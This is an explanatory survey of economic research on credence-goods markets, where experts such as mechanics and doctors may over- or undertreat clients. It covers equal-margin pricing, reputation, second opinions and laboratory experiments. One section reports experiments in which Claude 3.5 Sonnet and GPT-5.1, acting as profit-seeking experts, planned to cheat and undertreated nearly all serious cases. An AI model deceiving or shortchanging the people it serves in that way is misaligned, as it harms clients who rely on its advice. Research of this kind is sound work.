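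A single expert has no such rival, but clients can still discipline him by refusing treatment. Fong (2005), in *When Do Experts Cheat and Whom Do They Target?*, considers an expert who cannot charge a single price because a client's expected loss is less than the cost of the serious treatment. The running example meets this condition if only 5 clients in 100 have a serious problem. Each client's expected loss is then 55, so nobody will pay 60 for an unspecified cure, and at any lower price the expert would turn serious cases away.

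The expert can instead post prices of 50 and 150 and tell the truth, if clients refuse the serious treatment often enough. When clients could verify the treatment, they accepted it 1 time in 3 at these prices. When the work is hidden, a false alarm that the client believes earns him 130 instead of 90. To keep him honest, clients can then accept only 3 times in 13, which leaves 10 in 13 serious problems untreated.

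In Fong's theory, cheating arises when the expert can see that some clients value a cure more than others but can post only one price list. Suppose most clients are as before, while a few wealthier ones would lose 250 from a serious problem. The expert keeps his prices at 50 and 150 to suit the majority. A wealthy client who trusted him would pay 150 whenever he called her problem serious, so he would always call it serious, and she would be wrong to trust him. In equilibrium, he overcharges just often enough to make her indifferent between paying and refusing. Of every 100 wealthy clients, 5 have serious problems, which he reports truthfully, and he also calls 5 of the 95 minor problems serious. Half of those who hear "serious" therefore have a serious problem, and their expected loss is exactly the 150 he charges.

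Fong concludes that cheating can substitute for price discrimination, and that experts target clients who value a cure highly or are expensive to treat. An expert who can post several price lists sells different advice to different clients, while an expert who can post only one may lie to clients who would have paid more.

Clients need not refuse so often if the expert can earn their trust another way. In *Using Customer Service to Build Clients' Trust*, Fong, Hu and colleagues let the expert provide customer service whenever he recommends the serious treatment. The service is worth less than it costs, but clients accept the treatment more often, and both efficiency and his profit rise.

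### Repeat business

An expert who depends on future clients risks losing them if he lies. In *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets*, Fong, Liu and Meng (2022) study how far this risk can keep him honest when a cured client never learns whether she needed the treatment. They find that it helps but never achieves full efficiency.

In the working paper's model (Fong, Liu and Meng, 2018), one expert meets a new client in each period. The client's problem is either serious or minor. The same treatment cures both, but it is worth its cost only if the problem is serious, so an honest expert sends clients with a minor problem home untreated. Each client's experience becomes public, as it might on a review website.

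Suppose a serious problem does harm of 150 and costs 60 to treat, while a minor one does harm of 40 and costs 45 to treat. One client in ten has a serious problem. Treating only the serious problems creates an average surplus of 0.1 × 90 = 9 per client. If the expert cared only about his profit from the current client, there would be no trade. He would not treat a serious problem for less than 60, and at any price above that he would recommend treatment to everyone. Clients expect to lose only 51 without treatment, so they would refuse.

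Now suppose the expert values the future. He charges 150 and recommends treatment only for serious problems. Clients usually accept but sometimes refuse, and a refusal reveals whether he was honest. The working paper gives the example of a patient who declines knee surgery and tries rest and exercise instead. The pain fades if the surgeon lied and gets worse if he told the truth. Once a client exposes a lie, nobody trusts the expert again.

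Let δ be the weight he gives to profit one period later. If c is the cost of treating a serious problem and c − ε the cost of treating a minor one, clients must accept with probability

1 − [(1 − δ)/(δq)] × [(l2 − c + ε)/(l2 − c)].

This approaches one as he becomes more patient but never reaches it. If clients always accepted, no lie would be discovered, and he would recommend treatment to everyone.

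Clients would have to refuse a less patient expert so often that he prefers to charge everyone 51, the expected loss, and treat every problem. He loses 9 on each serious problem and gains 6 on each minor one. He would like to turn serious cases away, but he would then lose all future business.

| Weight on the next period (δ) | What the expert does | How often clients accept | His profit per client | Surplus lost |
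|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | recommends honestly at 150 | 88% | 7.9 | 1.1, from untreated serious problems |
| 0.97 | recommends honestly at 150 | 64% | 5.8 | 3.2, from untreated serious problems |
| 0.9 | treats everyone at 51 | always | 4.5 | 4.5, from overtreatment |
| 0.6 | no trade | – | 0 | 9 |

The client gains nothing in any row, because Fong and colleagues select the equilibrium that is best for the expert. The lost surplus comes out of the expert's own profit. He would do better if treatment revealed which problem a client had, because she would then catch every lie. An expert with δ above about 0.92 could then be honest, have every recommendation accepted, and earn the full 9.

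In *Experts, trust and competition*, Gerlach and Li (2022) are more pessimistic about a single seller. Buyers in their model can also test an expert by ignoring his advice, but they don't come to trust a monopolist even if they interact with him endlessly. When sellers compete, recommendations become partly informative and buyers sometimes follow them.

Competition lets clients test an expert by asking another one, which leaves them better off than testing him by living with the problem. In an online appendix to the trust-building paper, Fong, Liu and Meng (2021) add several experts and a cost for each visit. A client whose first expert recommends treatment may go to a second. If the second expert finds only a minor problem, the first loses all future business. Every serious problem now gets treated, because a client who hears the same recommendation twice accepts it.

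Some lying has to remain, because nobody would pay for a second opinion if all experts were honest. In the example above, with two experts, a visit cost of 1 and δ = 0.9, the experts can charge 61. They recommend unnecessary treatment in only about one minor case in 180, but clients seek a second opinion 98% of the time. As visits become cheaper, lying disappears and clients receive nearly the whole surplus.

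Honesty is harder to sustain with more experts, because each has fewer future clients to lose. When visits cost almost nothing, δ must be at least 0.625 with two experts and 0.89 with ten. The working paper therefore favours policies that make second opinions cheaper, such as requiring insurers to cover them, over policies that increase the number of experts.

### When clients must also search for prices

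In the models above, clients see every expert's prices before visiting anyone. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* and find that lower search costs can lead to more cheating. In their model, clients can verify the treatment, but they learn an expert's recommendation and price only by visiting him. Some clients, called shoppers, visit every expert at no cost, while the others pay for each visit after the first.

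No single price can last in such a market. If all experts charged the same price above cost, one of them could charge slightly less and win all the shoppers. If they all charged only their costs, one could charge a little more and still keep the clients who would have to pay to look elsewhere. Experts therefore choose their prices at random within a range.

When search is cheap enough, all the experts are honest. Suppose there are two experts, half of the clients are shoppers, and a further visit costs the other clients 2.25. With the costs of the running example, the minor treatment sells for about 21.7 to 25 and the serious one for about 61.7 to 65. The margins on both treatments have the same distribution, between 1.7 and 5, so the expected profit is the same on both. Cao and colleagues say this generalises the equal-margin rule to markets with random prices.

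As search becomes more expensive, clients tolerate higher margins. The margin on the minor treatment can rise only until its price equals its value to the client, while the margin on the serious treatment can keep rising. Experts then start recommending the serious treatment for some minor problems, and for all of them if search is expensive enough.

Between these extremes, cheaper search can either reduce or increase cheating. If cheating is common, cheaper search mainly increases competition among dishonest experts, and more of them become honest. If cheating is rare, it may instead put more pressure on honest experts' profits, and cheating increases. A policy that makes search slightly cheaper could therefore make advice worse, even though making search cheap enough would eliminate cheating.

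## Whether equal margins make people honest in experiments

The theory assumes that an expert with equal margins treats his client correctly. Field studies could not test this assumption because researchers seldom knew both the cost of each treatment and which one the client needed. Laboratory experiments can test it because the experimenter sets both.

### A market with 936 students

Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind. They put 936 undergraduates into groups of four experts and four clients, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. As in the laboratory market described earlier, a cure was worth 10, the treatments cost 2 and 6, and the two problems were equally likely. Experts and clients each received 1.6 in any round in which they did not trade. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before taking part, and they earned 14 euros on average for about an hour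 and a half.

In each round, the expert posted his prices and the client decided whether to trade. If she traded, she had to accept the treatment he chose.

The experiment had 16 versions, which combined verifiability, liability, competition and the clients' ability to recognise experts from earlier rounds. In the simplest versions, each client met one randomly chosen expert. For these versions, theory predicts that nobody trades if there is neither verifiability nor liability, but that either one is enough for every client to trade and get the right treatment. With verifiability alone, it predicts that the expert posts prices of 6 and 10, for a margin of 4 on each treatment.

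| | Neither | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted share of clients who trade** | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Actual share** | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| **Serious problems undertreated** | 53% | 60% | – | – |
| **Minor problems overtreated** | 6% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| **Client's average payoff** | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |
| **Share of possible gains from trade realised** | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |

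Liability worked almost as well as theory predicts, and verifiability had no measurable effect. Without liability, clients would have earned more by never trading, since staying out paid 1.6, but they learned this slowly. They traded in 57% of the rounds that followed a cure and 32% of those that followed undertreatment.

The failure of verifiability does not by itself refute the equal-margin rule, because experts posted equal margins in only about 4% of cases. About 95% of their price lists had a larger margin on the minor treatment. The most common list, at 38%, charged 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, which gave margins of 4 and 2. Such lists make undertreatment more profitable, and 39% of experts gave every client the minor treatment in all 16 rounds, but 16% gave every client the right treatment.

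Experts overtreated 40% of clients with a minor problem when they posted equal-margin price lists, compared with 5% across all lists. This departs strikingly from the prediction, but it rests on very little data. According to a later reanalysis by Kerschbamer and colleagues, experts posted prices of 4 and 8 only 17 times in 704 opportunities, and 15 of those offers led to a trade. Three of the eight clients with a minor problem received the serious treatment, and none of the seven with a serious problem was undertreated.

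Competition brought prices closer to what theory predicts. The most common list in the competitive markets was 3 and 7, the equal-margin list predicted when clients can verify the treatment, but it made up only 11% of the lists posted. With competition and verifiability, 88% of clients traded, yet experts undertreated 53% of serious problems and the market realised 34% of the possible gains. When clients could also recognise individual experts, undertreatment fell to 36% and the market realised 46% of the gains.

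### Why a fair-minded expert may mistreat his client

In the experiment, experts avoided the price lists that should have earned them the most, and the few who posted equal margins often gave the wrong treatment. Kerschbamer and colleagues think both puzzling results arose because many people care about others' earnings as well as their own.

At prices of 4 and 8, the expert earns 2 whichever treatment he gives, so only the client's payoff depends on his choice. If her problem is minor, she ends up with 6 after the right treatment and 2 after the serious one. If it is serious, she ends up with 2 after the right treatment and loses 4 after the minor one.

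A well-meaning expert treats both problems correctly, and a spiteful one treats both wrongly. An expert who dislikes inequality treats a serious problem correctly, because he and the client then get 2 each. But when the problem is minor, correct treatment would give the client three times as much as he gets. He can make their payoffs equal, at no cost to himself, by giving her a treatment she does not need. Dulleck and colleagues note that any theory in which people prefer equal payoffs predicts overtreatment at these prices.

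Whether this expert is honest at equal margins depends on how large the margins are. At prices of 6 and 10, he earns 4 from either treatment. A client with a minor problem also gets 4 if he treats her correctly but nothing if he overtreats her, so he treats her correctly. A client with a serious problem gets 0 from the right treatment and loses 6 from the wrong one, so he treats her correctly too, because he doesn't want to be even further ahead of her. At the competitive prices of 3 and 7, he earns only 1 from either treatment. A client with a minor problem then gets 7 if he treats her correctly and 3 if he overtreats her, so he overtreats her to narrow the gap between their payoffs.

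The same thing happens in the running example if the expert compares his profit with what the client gains over buying nothing. At the competitive prices of 20 and 60, he earns nothing. A client with a minor problem gains 30 from the right treatment and loses 10 from the wrong one. A client with a serious problem gains 90 from the right treatment and loses 20 from the wrong one. If the expert dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead, he prefers the wrong treatment in both cases. At prices of 62 and 102, he earns 42 and treats minor problems correctly. He also treats serious ones correctly unless he dislikes being slightly behind far more than being a long way ahead. Competition gives the client the whole surplus if experts are selfish but well-meaning, but if they resent earning less than she does, low margins may lead them to choose the wrong treatment, which eliminates the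 surplus.

These motives also explain why 6 and 8 are popular prices. With correct treatment, the expert and the client each get 4 when the problem is minor and 2 when it is serious. If the expert undertreated a serious problem, he would earn 4 and the client would lose 6. An expert who would give up 2 to avoid being 10 ahead of her therefore treats everyone correctly at prices that should, according to the lemma, lead to undertreatment. A dislike of inequality can make an expert honest far from the equal-margin line, and it can also make him dishonest at some prices on the line. A selfish expert can post the same prices of 6 and 8, though, and the client cannot tell which kind of expert she faces.

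### When the experimenter sets the prices

Since experts so rarely chose equal margins, Kerschbamer and colleagues ran a new experiment with 128 participants in which a computer imposed the prices. The serious treatment always cost the client 8, and the price of the minor one varied at random from round to round. One version used five prices, from 3 to 7, and the other left out 3. Clients could verify the treatment. The table covers the last ten rounds, and where it gives two figures, there is one for each version.

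| Prices | Margins | What a selfish expert should do | Serious problems undertreated | Minor problems overtreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | always the serious treatment | 5% | 91% |
| 4 and 8 | 2 and 2 | the treatment that fits | 10%, 24% | 33%, 53% |
| 5 and 8 | 3 and 2 | always the minor treatment | 74%, 78% | 0%, 10% |
| 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | always the minor treatment | 88%, 77% | 8%, 0% |
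| 7 and 8 | 5 and 2 | always the minor treatment | 82%, 64% | 0%, 0% |

Margins clearly mattered. When the price of the minor treatment rose from 4 to 5, most experts switched to undertreating serious problems. Equal margins also led to the least waste. Overtreatment wastes 4 in this market and undertreatment wastes 6, so the rates in the table imply an average waste of 1.0 or 1.8 per treated client at the equal-margin prices of 4 and 8, and at least 1.9 at every other price list. But theory predicts no waste at equal margins, and these losses are sizable compared with the average surplus of 6 that correct treatment would create.

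The researchers also classified individual experts. They looked at what each expert did at the prices 4 and 8, where his decision cost him nothing, and at whether he would give up money to do the same at the other prices. Of the 64 experts, 53 behaved consistently enough and treated enough clients to be classified.

| What the expert wants | His choice at 4 and 8 | Would pay for it | Does it only when it is free |
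|---|---|---|---|
| Clients to do well | the treatment that fits | 13 | 13 |
| Equal payoffs | always the serious treatment | 10 | 3 |
| Clients to do badly | always the wrong treatment | 0 | 3 |
| Unequal payoffs | always the minor treatment | 0 | 2 |
| Only his own profit | no fixed pattern | – | 9 |

Just under half of these experts, 26 of 53, treated both problems correctly at equal margins. Only 13 matched the textbook assumption, serving the client when it cost them nothing and otherwise choosing whatever paid them more. The other 13 stayed honest even when they earned less by doing so. Few experts were spiteful, and none gave up money to harm a client. Most of the harm to clients at equal margins came from experts who wanted a fair outcome or were indifferent.

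Experts who cared about others earned slightly less. Those who would pay for equal payoffs earned an average of 2.22 per trade, and those who would pay to help their clients earned 2.37, compared with 2.48 for the rest.

The same mixture of motives does little harm when experts are liable and clients cannot verify the treatment. A client with a minor problem pays the higher price whichever treatment she gets, so overtreating her costs the expert 4 and leaves her payoff unchanged. A spiteful expert gains nothing by it, and an envious one falls further behind the client. Liability also rules out undertreatment. Dulleck and colleagues argue that this is why liability worked almost as predicted and verifiability did not.

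### Conscience and the cost of lying

Liu (2006), in *Credence Goods Markets with Conscientious and Selfish Experts*, published in 2011, finds that a market with more conscientious experts does not always serve its clients better. The model has a single expert, who may be selfish or conscientious, and the client does not know which. Both kinds value profit, but a conscientious expert also gets satisfaction equal to k times the loss he prevents by solving the client's problem. Liu assumes k is large enough that a conscientious expert would cure a serious problem without payment. The client can verify that her problem is gone, but not which treatment the expert used, and she may refuse his offer.

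The model applies when a client's expected loss is too small to justify the cost of the serious treatment, as in the running example when only 5 clients in 100 have a serious problem. Two outcomes are then possible. In one, conscientious and selfish experts post different prices. The conscientious expert charges a single price of about 51 and cures everyone, including the clients on whom he loses money. As in Fong's model, the selfish expert posts prices of 50 and 150 and tells the truth, but he sells the serious treatment only 3 times in 13.

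In the other outcome, both post the same single price. The conscientious expert again cures everyone, while the selfish one treats minor problems and turns serious ones away. A client who receives an offer knows that it may come from a conscientious expert, who would make it even if her problem were serious. She is therefore willing to pay more than the 50 that a minor problem would cost her. If λ is the share of conscientious experts, she will pay up to

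(qλ × l2 + (1 − q) × l1) / (qλ + 1 − q).

This limit rises with λ. In the example, once λ exceeds about 21%, a selfish expert earns more by charging the same price as a conscientious one, and Liu assumes that the players settle on the outcome that pays both kinds of expert the most. As the share of conscientious experts rises from 20% to 25%, the share of serious problems left untreated rises from 62% to 75%, because the selfish experts now refuse every serious case. The untreated share returns to 62% only when about 38% of experts are conscientious.

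Liu's expert cares about the result for the client. An expert may also dislike deceiving her, whatever the result. In Chen's model of social norms, he dislikes both cheating and being thought a cheat, but being thought a cheat is a concern only if the client has some reason to suspect him. Vranceanu and colleagues consider a market in which lies are never discovered, so guilt is the only deterrent to lying.

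Their expert diagnoses the problem, then names a treatment and a price. He is liable for a cure, but the client cannot verify what he did. He can therefore call a minor problem serious, give the minor treatment and collect the higher price. Experts differ in how much they dislike lying, and each lies if the extra money outweighs that dislike. The client refuses any price that she considers an unfair share of the gains.

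The client's sense of fairness limits how much an expert can earn by lying. Suppose a cure is worth 100 to her, the minor treatment costs the expert 20 and the serious one costs 60, and she refuses any price that gives the expert more than half the gain. She will pay 60 for the minor treatment. If she believes every expert, she will pay 80 for the serious one, so an expert who charges for the serious treatment but provides the minor one earns 20 more than an honest expert would. If she thinks half of the experts who say "serious" are lying, she estimates their average cost at 40 and will pay only 70. Lying then earns only 10 extra, and experts with a moderate dislike of lying stop doing it. In equilibrium, the share of experts she expects to lie matches the share who do lie at the price she accepts.

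Mistaken diagnoses make it harder for a client to judge an expert, because she cannot tell honest errors from lies. If a third of problems are serious and an honest expert mistakes a minor problem for a serious one 20% of the time, his warning that a problem is serious is right only 71% of the time.

When Vranceanu and colleagues tested the model in a laboratory, about 60% of experts exaggerated when they saw a minor problem. Only about 5% never lied, even when lying would have earned them more. Clients accepted roughly 80% of the high-priced offers and still gained on average.

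These figures measure whether a dislike of lying can outweigh a profit. At equal margins lying brings no extra profit, so a slight dislike of it is enough to keep a selfish expert honest, as with the slight guilt described earlier. The experiments with equal margins gave this dislike little chance to affect behavior, because experts in them only chose a treatment and never had to tell the client what was wrong with her. A mechanic who overtreats a customer usually has to tell her in person that she needs a new cooler. Vranceanu and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Beck and others in which experts who had promised fair treatment were less likely to deceive their clients.

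### Language models in the expert's role

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Alexander Erlei used the amounts from the 2011 experiment, with four competing experts and a single round. In one experiment, Erlei told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to care only about the expert's payoff and let human clients decide whether to buy from it. After receiving data from 300 human decisions, the model chose equal margins when clients could verify the treatment, charging 4 for the minor treatment and 8 for the serious one. About two-thirds of clients bought from it, the same share as bought from human experts. It gave all of them the minor treatment, although the serious one would have earned it just as much. Four clients together earned 4.8 on average, compared with 8.6 with human experts and 6.4 if they had all stayed away.

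Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 play both experts and clients and varied the experts' instructions. In single-round markets with verifiability, experts told to maximise their own payoff posted equal-margin prices of 5 and 9 but still planned to cheat, and no client bought from them. Clients did buy from experts with no stated goal, apparently because their prices of 4 and 7 were low, and those experts undertreated them. The next table covers markets of 16 rounds in which clients could verify the treatment but could not recognise individual experts. Its first row gives the results for students in the 2011 experiment.

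| Experts and their goal | Serious problems undertreated | Expert's profit | Client's payoff | Share of possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 53% | 1.96 | 2.18 | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 0.69 | 1.33 | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 97% | 0.54 | 1.93 | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | under 1% | 0.85 | 4.04 | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 3% | 0.31 | 5.56 | 95% |

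The students' profits are not comparable with the others', because the students also received 1.6 in any round without a client. Among the language models, a single sentence of instruction reduced undertreatment from almost every serious case to almost none. Most of the added surplus went to clients. Experts told to be fair overtreated many minor problems, as the theory of inequality aversion predicts, but they still earned more than those told to maximise their own payoff.

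Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goal. Many chose to maximize both sides' total payoff rather than their own. When clients could see the goal, these experts took business from selfish ones and the market became highly efficient, even without verifiability or liability. The gain disappeared when the goal was hidden. These results are a poor guide to how a commercial adviser would behave, because they come from two language models that newer ones have since replaced, and the prompts told the models to act as participants in an experiment.

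### From students to professionals

Experts still mistreated clients a good deal under equal margins, even where the experimenter knew the costs and the right treatment, so the cause must be the experts' motives. It is much harder to say how much mistreatment to expect from a working mechanic or surgeon.

The experiment with imposed prices included only one equal-margin list, 4 and 8. Kerschbamer and colleagues chose it because different motives lead to different choices at those prices. A dislike of inequality leads to overtreatment there, but at 6 and 10, people with that dislike should have treated every client correctly. The overtreatment rate of 33% to 53% is therefore specific to prices of 4 and 8.

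Professionals may also compare themselves with their clients differently from experts in the laboratory. The laboratory expert knows that a correctly treated client will get 6 while he gets 2. A surgeon is often richer than the patient, and the patient's benefit is health instead of money. Envy may then matter less, and a dislike of inequality could even benefit the patient.

Results also depend on who takes part and how the game is designed. Erlei's human experts, 300 Americans recruited online, played without repetition and were far more honest than the students. Only 15% to 20% chose to overcharge, compared with an overcharging rate of 88% among the students when neither protection applied. They also posted equal margins more often than the language models did. But verifiability again did not change how many clients took part, while liability raised participation from about 65% to about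 80%.

Undertreatment was the larger problem among the students in the experiment, but Dulleck and colleagues consider overtreatment the larger problem in health care. The experiment lacked several conditions that may encourage doctors to overtreat. Dulleck and colleagues point out that doctors often work at prices set by others, which may favour the more expensive treatment. Insured patients also have less reason to object to unnecessary care, and doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis and fear a lawsuit have a reason to do too much.

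Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that clients and employers should consider whom they hire as well as how they pay. An expert who cares about his clients stays honest even when margins are slightly unequal, so hiring one partly solves the problem that only the expert knows his costs. They suggest that medical schools and employers could look for a record of volunteer work, which should be easier for people who care about others. They did not test whether such a record predicts honest treatment, and selfish applicants can also volunteer if they learn that selectors look for it.
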